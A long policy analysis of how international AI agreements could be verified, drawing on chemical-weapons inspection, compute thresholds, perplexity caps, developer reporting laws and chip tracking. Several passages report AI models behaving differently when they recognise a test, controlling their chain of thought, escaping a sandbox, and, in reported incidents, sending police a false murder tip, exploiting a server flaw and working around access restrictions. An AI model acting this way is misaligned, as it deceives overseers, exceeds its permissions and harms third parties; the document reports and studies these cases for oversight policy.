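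Russia's veto blocked changes to the common list on quantum computers, even though governments had wording they could use and several adopted it nationally within a year or two. The OPCW's procedure handled a hostile member better. When Russia objected to the Novichok proposal in 2019, the proposal went to a conference on a fixed date. Two-thirds of the members could have outvoted Russia there if talks had failed, so Russia had a reason to settle.

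The committees needed no government's consent, and their two most recent texts took between four and seven years. They could also leave difficult definitions open. Rules that inspectors use to decide which site to enter, or that customs officers use to decide which box to hold, have to be more exact, and the intrusion software case shows the consequences of getting a definition wrong. A compute threshold in an AI agreement would need the same exactness.

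## What can be observed in the development of advanced AI

An exact rule on AI is useful only if a monitor can observe whatever the rule limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem into declared and undeclared activity. For declared activity, the monitor has to confirm that a model has the properties its developer reported and came from the reported data, code and computation. To rule out undeclared activity, the monitor has to account for all the work that known data centres do and satisfy itself that nobody has hidden ones. Routine chemical inspections, by comparison, do not search for hidden sites.

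### Seven commitments and the traces they leave

| Commitment | Trace a monitor could look for | How easily a party could hide a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the number of AI chips held | Manufacturing and sales records, buildings, power lines, cooling equipment | Hard for tens of thousands of chips in one place, easy for a few hundred |
| Limit or declare large training runs | Months of heavy power use, constant traffic between chips, job records | Hard at one large site, easier across several small ones |
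| Limit compute for running models or for AI research | Job records, customer accounts, traffic patterns | Easy unless the monitor has access to the data centre |
| Perform safety tests | Test logs, results, a digital fingerprint of the tested model | Easy to run weak tests, harder to invent a full set of records |
| Keep model behaviour within limits | The model's answers and actions | Easy if the model behaves differently during tests |
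| Protect model weights from theft | Access logs, outgoing data, locks and guards | Hard to hide poor security from an inspector, easy to hide a theft |
| Report incidents | Complaints from victims, accounts from staff, internal logs | Hard once outsiders suffer harm, easy while the incident stays inside the company |

Chips and large training runs leave traces outside the data center. Ten thousand H100 chips and their cooling draw roughly 14 megawatts, enough for more than 10,000 homes. The electricity supplier would know about a load this large, and a satellite could photograph the cooling equipment.

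How a party uses its chips is harder to see. In most large training runs, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, whereas a model that answers customers' questions can run on small groups of chips that exchange little data with one another. A monitor inside the data centre could measure this difference, but the difference is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, much of the work consists of running the model, as it does when the model answers customers. Research is even harder to identify because it often consists of many small experiments.

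A developer that promises to run safety tests can show a monitor its test logs, but it may have tested a weaker version of the model than the one it released. Comparing digital fingerprints of the two model files would show whether they are the same, but not whether the tests were any good.

Theft of a model's weights, or parameters, is difficult to detect because copying them leaves the originals in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. Inspectors can check who has access to the weights, but they can't confirm that no copy exists elsewhere.

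Outsiders often learn about internal incidents only if the company tells them. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for training. A power meter might have registered the pause, but not the reason for it.

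### Why monitors would start with compute

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, gives five reasons for starting verification with compute. Developers need it, and the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are easy to see. Governments can withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Monitors can count chips and the operations they perform. Few firms are involved in making AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

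AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) disputes that governments can withhold chips effectively. It argues that AI has no equivalent to the plutonium or enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need. Smugglers have moved large numbers of chips to China, Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up, and better algorithms can make up for older hardware. A little plutonium also matters far more than a few chips, because a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, while AI becomes more useful by degrees.

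These are good arguments against relying on denial. They are weaker against an agreement in which both sides accept limits, because a monitor would need to count chips, not withhold them. The count would include Chinese-made chips, provided China declared them and let someone check the declaration.

### What weakens a compute limit

Most limits on training runs assume that a dangerous model needs a large run. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold used in several US laws. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability. McCandlish warned that a 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss strong models, and said that Anthropic had been recommending 10²⁵ since June, although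 the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the disclosed figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. A reply points out that the disclosure refers to "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones could still be above the threshold. Even so, the smaller models show that a developer can get close to the frontier with a training run that a rule with that threshold would not cover.

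Developers can also split a training run across data centres. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that training across distant data centres will soon lose little efficiency, and conclude that monitoring must cover small data centres as well as large ones. They call this assumption pessimistic, and chose it so that their proposals would still work if it came true.

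A limit on training also doesn't cover computation used afterwards. A company can have a finished model work longer on each problem, or run thousands of copies at once. Someone who steals the weights gets the model without doing any training and needs only enough chips to run it.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can legally download, create a similar problem. AI Frontiers argues that if they follow the leading models closely enough to serve most business, criminal and military purposes, there is no small group of companies or machines left to control. Limiting who may train the most advanced models would then only delay other people's access to similar abilities, unless the limit also applied to open-weight developers.

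### How a fixed threshold loses force

Efficiency gains steadily reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used scores on many different tests and found higher but broadly consistent rates of improvement.

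Suppose an agreement requires states to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations, and that a certain dangerous ability needs exactly that much on the day the agreement takes effect. With a halving time of eight months, the compute needed after t months is

10²⁶ × 2^(−t/8)

The table assumes, as in the earlier training example, that each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second.

| Years after the agreement | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 289 days |
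|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 289 days | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 102 days | 3,500 |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 36 days | 1,250 |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 13 days | 440 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 days | 160 |

A run that was just large enough to declare at the start is only an eighth of the size that must be declared two years later. It also leaves less physical evidence, since by then its 1,250 chips would draw less than two megawatts, no more than a large hospital might use. Baker and colleagues designed their proposals for thousands of chips working for several months, and by the fourth year this run would be far below that scale.

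The threshold of 10²⁶ operations first appeared in a US executive order in October 2023. At the same rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations then would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in December 2026, which is below even the lower threshold that Anthropic recommends.

The rate at which compute needs fall is uncertain. If they halve every 14 months, they take almost four years to fall to a tenth, but if they halve every five months, they take less than a year and a half. Neither study covers 2026, when progress in the first stage of training sped up sharply at OpenAI. An agreement could lower its threshold automatically every year, which would avoid repeated negotiations. But it would then apply to a growing number of ordinary companies, and eventually the monitor would have to check clusters that a university could afford.

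### Why promises about model behaviour are harder to check

An agreement could avoid this problem by limiting what models do, regardless of how much compute went into them. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify. Examining a model's internal workings cannot yet prove to another party that the model lacks a dangerous ability or tendency. Monitors therefore have to rely mainly on tests, but Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, has argued that tests of AI capabilities are not on track to do what policymakers expect of them.

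A test that draws out a dangerous ability shows that the model has it, but a test that finds nothing doesn't rule it out, because a more skilful tester might find it. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000. A monitor that runs 3,000 tests has a 26 per cent chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰), but if customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will misbehave about 100 times in that day.

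This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. Unlike a drum of chemicals, whose contents stay the same when an inspector is present, a model that recognises a test may act differently during it. Anthropic ran automated audits of four recent models and found that Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, showed the most awareness of being tested and had the best score for good behaviour, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The score alone can't show whether Fable 5.2 is the best behaved of the four or is better at noticing when somebody is checking.

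Many developers and testers read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering, to see why it acted as it did. This evidence is getting weaker. According to 机器之心, OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra model had become somewhat less readable. 机器之心 also reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked. An inspector has to plan for a developer who might make such a request, although a model's compliance does not show that it would disguise its reasoning unprompted.

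### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that lies between counting chips and testing finished models. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and only afterwards use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining. If it gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the fragments that actually come next, then

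perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ]

A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) on 22 November. He suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea eight days later. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

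Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it measures the result of training. If a better algorithm produces the same model with a tenth of the operations, a compute threshold may miss the model, but its perplexity stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

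On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own figures and explained why he would not base a limit on them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) values loss as a research tool but objects that it does not account for reinforcement learning. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The scores below are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. Faisal (2026) also reports them in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

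| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining had improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so such a limit set in 2023 might have allowed most of the company's progress up to late 2025.

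A cap could still slow development. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that open-weight models with the same perplexity improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models overall (range 35 to 75 per cent). If closed models followed the same pattern, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies under a cap would have more reason to improve the later stages of training.

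Kaplan's next objection is that developers could easily make their pretraining loss look worse. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company could change how it finishes pretraining, report a poor figure and recover the lost performance afterwards. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, but could otherwise be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but they would need to read the training code and data to find subtler ones.

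Kaplan also fears that a cap would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's audits, average misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest of the four models to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence because it covers only four models from one company, and the model with the best score was also the most aware of being tested. Kaplan acknowledges a risk on the other side as well, because OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without visible reasoning.

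Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite these faults, provided that a competent third party judges compliance. They think such a body could fairly easily make a shared set of texts for testing every company's models, so that developers would no longer each use their own data. They worry more that companies under a cap would keep finding better training methods without using them, and that a company leaving the agreement could then apply them all at once. A monitor might have little time to respond, even if it noticed the breach immediately.

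Kaplan would combine loss with a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. This would cover more of what matters than perplexity alone, but two of the measures depend on testing a model that may recognise the test. The approach also requires much deeper access than counting chips, and a US company that accepts domestic evaluators would be far less willing to admit Chinese ones.

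### Where chemicals and AI differ

Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to explain why some dual-use technologies are easier to control than others. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. When these uses look alike, detecting a violation requires more intrusive monitoring. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and the armed forces. The deeper the integration, the more unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to see.

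Military and civilian uses of chemicals are only sometimes easy to tell apart. Sarin has almost no civilian use, so a tank of it is clearly meant for weapons, but thiodiglycol is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Chemicals are also deeply integrated into the civilian economy, with more than 5,000 plants open to inspection. Fairly intrusive inspections are still tolerable because an ordinary pesticide factory holds few military secrets and managed access has protected most of its commercial ones.

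Two features of AI make it hard to verify how it is used. First, the same chip, and often the same model, can answer a customer's question and then analyse satellite photographs for an army, with no outward difference. Second, companies, hospitals, banks and intelligence agencies may all use the same data centre, so an inspector who closely examined the computing done there could learn confidential information about any of them.

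If an agreement limits every large training run, whatever its purpose, monitors have to establish only the size of each run, not whether its use is military or civilian. But governments would have to give up some civilian benefits, which they rarely want to do. Limiting AI-enabled weapons would affect the civilian economy less, but monitors would have to examine software inside equipment that armies keep secret. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of such weapons even after five years of serious effort, whereas they think the same effort could make rules on data-centre computation verifiable. They also recommend building AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors see less of what is unrelated to the inspection.

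## Reports that AI developers and states already file

No treaty gives inspectors the right to enter an AI data centre. Governments learn about advanced AI mainly from documents that developers write about their own models. Since 2025, several laws and voluntary schemes have specified what these documents should contain. They resemble the declarations that a chemical firm sends to its national authority more than the reports that governments send to treaty bodies in Geneva. But no international body yet turns them into national declarations that another country could check.

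### The Council of Europe's convention

No state has yet filed a report under the only binding AI treaty that requires states to report. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), each party must ensure that public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must also address risks from private companies, but can choose how. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to companies through its own AI Act, while Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures", according to Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty register.

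Each party has to report on these measures within two years of joining and "periodically thereafter". The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, which decides the format of the reports and can make recommendations and hold public hearings. The treaty creates no committee of independent experts, no complaints procedure above the national level and no penalty for a false report. But it requires every party to have an independent national body that oversees compliance, and this body could contradict its government's account, as a national human rights institution can before the treaty bodies in Geneva.

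The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. The Dutch register listed no other ratifications at the start of September, although a Council of Europe leaflet gave the number of signatories as 21. If four more parties had ratified on 5 December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027 and the first reports would be due by April 2029. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability keeps halving every eight months, it would fall to about an eleventh of its December 2026 level by April 2029, 28 months later.

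The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. A large training run would usually fall under one of these exemptions until the model was released. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions to limit the treaty's effect.

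A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, regretted that the draft did not cover companies and public bodies equally. It hoped that reporting, peer pressure and "dynamic interpretation" by the Conference would bring progress over time. Human rights committees have applied old treaties to new technology in this way, but their members are independent experts, whereas here governments would be interpreting their own duties.

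### What developers have to file

| Scheme | Who reports, and to whom | What they report, and when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima framework | Developers that volunteer, to the OECD | Answers to a questionnaire, with yearly updates | Anyone who reads the published answers |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market, to the European Commission's AI Office | A safety framework, a report on each model, serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
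| California, SB 53 | Large developers, to the public and the state's emergency office | A framework reviewed yearly, a report with each new frontier model, incidents within 15 days | The attorney general, if a breach comes to light |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, to the public and the state | A framework, incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
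| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | Large developers | Similar duties, and a yearly audit from 2028 | Independent auditors |
| White House accord | Six US companies | Internal controls and monitoring, with audits and board oversight | Auditors that the companies hire |

The OECD began collecting answers from AI developers in February 2025 under the Hiroshima framework, named after the city where the G7 countries met in 2023. Developers explain how they identify risks, protect their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google and several Japanese technology companies. The OECD does not verify the answers, and the scheme has no penalty for misleading ones.

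The EU's rules are much stronger. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce duties that had applied to new models for a year. The strictest duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, who must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A code of practice adds the details, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

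A developer that gives the AI Office incorrect or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The main weakness of the EU's system is the confidentiality of the full model reports, which prevents outside researchers from checking them for mistakes.

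California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Besides publishing documents, these companies send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But it requires reports on new models only above the 10²⁶ threshold, and Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were below it. Anthropic still publishes a system card, its own report on a model's abilities and risks, with every release, but a less forthcoming company with equally efficient training methods could release a model near the frontier without reporting on it.

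*New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article on the payments news site The Paypers, reports that New York has opened registration for developers. Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first for a US state.

In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public must register their algorithms and submit a security assessment to the internet regulator, which has approved hundreds of services. The assessment deals largely with the content a model generates, including political content. The public register lists little more than names, so a foreign government would learn almost nothing from it about compute or dangerous abilities.

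### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation. A company that breaks a "morally binding" commitment risks embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law.

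Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards those auditors should apply.

A field experiment in India shows why it matters who hires the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat that had to pay private firms to measure their pollution. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. The researchers randomly chose half of the factories, assigned their auditors by lottery, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some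 of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The safety of an AI model is harder to measure than smoke, so an AI auditor who wants to keep a client has even more room to report favourable results.

### How complete the reports are

Wang, Huang and colleagues examined an earlier set of eight commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Companies had made these commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, on subjects such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. The researchers used a rubric to score 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, but the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent,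 and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the company disclosed nothing that earned a mark. Its security might be excellent, and it might have withheld details to avoid helping thieves. A public report cannot avoid this trade-off between transparency and security, but an inspector bound by confidentiality rules might.

California and the EU now require safety frameworks from AI developers. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent, so the low scores were partly an industry-wide problem. They also reflect a demanding standard, written for industries with decades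 of accident records.

Disclosure can also decline. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 questions about topics such as training data, compute and how people use the model. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed the questions and the companies they scored, so greater secrecy doesn't explain the whole fall. Like the other two studies, the index measures what companies disclose, so a false answer could earn as many points as a true one.

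### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. In an automated test, the model had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions banned logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

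The false tip from a Claude model was marked as spam and went no further. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, and then found it in their records. Police called the delay "unacceptable". Two days later, Anthropic described this and other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved and turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

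An outside monitor was unlikely to find this, because satellites and power meters cannot detect a web form and the police had no reason to search their spam. Once Anthropic disclosed the tip, the police could confirm it from their own files, much as an importer's records can confirm an exporter's. Readers can't confirm most of the other cases, because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

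An earlier disclosure shows that what a company reports depends on which records it searches. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling files for METR, the outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident from January.

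Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is reassuring, but a Claude model might share the blind spots of the Claude models it was checking. Preparing to show the files to an outsider exposed the original gap, which is an argument for outside review even when the reviewer finds nothing.

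The new laws would probably not have revealed the Philadelphia tip any sooner. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, other catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that materially raise catastrophic risk. A false tip in a spam folder would not qualify. The 15-day reporting deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that takes 81 days to notice one can still report it on time.

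Counting reports can therefore reward poor monitoring. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents a year, and each reports every incident it detects. One detects 60 and the other detects five. Both have been honest, but the second looks twelve times safer. A regulator could correct for this by asking how many transcripts each company searched, and by planting test incidents to see how many each company's monitoring catches.

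### Who can contradict a developer

Simmons and Creamer argue that human rights reporting helps because people at home use the published reviews to press their government. Such pressure requires a public text, repeated review, informed critics and insiders who can speak safely.

AI reporting is strongest on the first. California's frameworks and the Hiroshima answers are public, and researchers have already scored similar documents. Repeated review is weaker. Companies must update their reports, but nobody questions them in public on a fixed schedule and follows up on the previous year's criticisms. The EU's AI Office could ask such questions, but mostly in private.

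Some critics are well informed, but their knowledge often depends on access that a developer can withdraw. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI. The Institute for Progress found that the letter gave no specific justification for its three main claims, including that companies are close to automating their own research. It concluded that judging these claims takes more than open letters and companies' private studies. The signatories may well have had better evidence, but much of it would have been confidential.

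### Protection for people inside the companies

Employees could disclose an undeclared training run or a false safety report, but fear of retaliation may stop them. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then released former employees from these terms. A law protecting employees who report problems therefore needs to cover contracts that restrict what they can say, as well as dismissal.

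SB 53 prohibits retaliation and contracts that prevent protected disclosures, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An electrician or network engineer who noticed an undeclared cluster would have to rely on California's general law, which protects people who report lawbreaking. Federal law protects people who report particular offences, such as securities fraud, but offers little to those who report legal dangers. IFP wants Congress to legislate on AI whistleblowers.

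EU law gives whistleblowers broader protection. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and an employer accused of retaliation has to prove that it had another reason for its actions. The AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting channel. However, most staff of the leading developers work in the United States, Britain or China, where the directive is of limited help.

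The Chinese government encourages insiders to report violations to the authorities, and in 2019 the State Council told regulators to reward and protect those who report serious ones. Going public is much riskier. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the disease later named Covid-19. Someone who told a foreign monitor about a secret data centre could face prosecution under laws on state secrets and espionage. An AI agreement could oblige each side to protect people who contact its monitors, but a Chinese engineer would have good reason to doubt that promise, and an American with a security clearance might doubt it too.

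### A foundation for inspections or a substitute

The best argument for reporting is that it gives inspectors claims to check. An AI inspector could check model reports against incident logs and records of computing jobs, as chemical inspectors check declarations against invoices, but only if companies have kept those logs and records in a consistent form. In August, Anthropic was able to find an incident from January because it still had the transcripts. A rule requiring developers to keep such records for several years might help a future inspector more than any published summary, without revealing anything to rivals in the meantime. Reporting laws also create the offices and trained staff that an agreement between governments would need, a role that national authorities fill for the OPCW.

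The opposing argument is that a government that collects reports may feel it has dealt with the problem. Checking reports costs far more than collecting them. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, about twice what the OPCW spends on verification worldwide. If a legislature requires reports but does not fund anyone to test them, companies bear the cost of writing them and the public gets little assurance.

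*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would go well beyond reporting. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and governance, and an international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Tests cannot certify that a model is safe, so it matters who has the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues note that some researchers would design tests to show policymakers that a model is dangerous, while others would require the developer to supply positive evidence of safety. California follows neither approach. A developer there may release a model after describing its risks, and the state has to prove that the description was false.

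The more immediate danger is that the rules give companies a reason to promise little. Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own framework and can be fined for breaking it. A company that commits to stopping a release whenever a test finds a dangerous ability takes on a legal risk that a competitor avoids by promising only to "consider" the result. An auditor who checks each company only against its own framework would more easily pass the company with the vaguer framework.

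## Proposals for tracking chips and inspecting data centres

AI developers report on their own models, and few outsiders can check those reports against records from the machines that did the work. Several research groups have designed ways to do this. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight proposals into three tasks: tracking new chips from the factory, finding chips that are already hidden, and checking that known chips are not used for anything forbidden. They found that most of the attention has gone to known chips. But closely monitoring one data centre achieves little if another is running in secret, so an inspector would start by counting the chips.

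### Counting the chips

The count begins with factory records. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, also dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Monitors could therefore check one company's records against another's. If each AI chip needed six stacks of memory, and the memory makers sold 6.6 million stacks in a year when TSMC declared a million chips, the 600,000 extra stacks would be enough for another 100,000 chips and would have to be accounted for.

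Each chip would then enter a registry under its serial number, and its owner would report every sale, move and disposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to how inspectors account for nuclear material. It rates a registry as feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make suitably advanced chips in 2023. Governments can already analyse trade data.

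Chips sold before the registry existed are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect many of the others to be traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If each of these performed like an H100 and someone linked them all, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three days. They probably have many different owners, so this is an upper limit on what a hidden project could do.

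Inspectors would also visit declared data centres to count the chips and install cameras that show whether any are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says governments could start doing this immediately. It is a survey written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. The main drawback is political, because the owner has to let inspectors in.

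Inspectors do not need to read every serial number. If 100 of the 10,000 chips at a site are missing or fake, a random check of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Each chip should also sign a message with its secret key, since US prosecutors allege that smugglers have set out replica servers for auditors to count.

Between visits, chips could confirm their location with the timed signals that Congress may require for exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that manufacturers could add this function through a firmware update. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes an extra chip that checks location over the mobile phone network and can act against a processor outside its authorised area. A government might hesitate to run its hospitals on processors that a rival could switch off. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend requiring several parties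 to approve any enforcement by a monitoring device.

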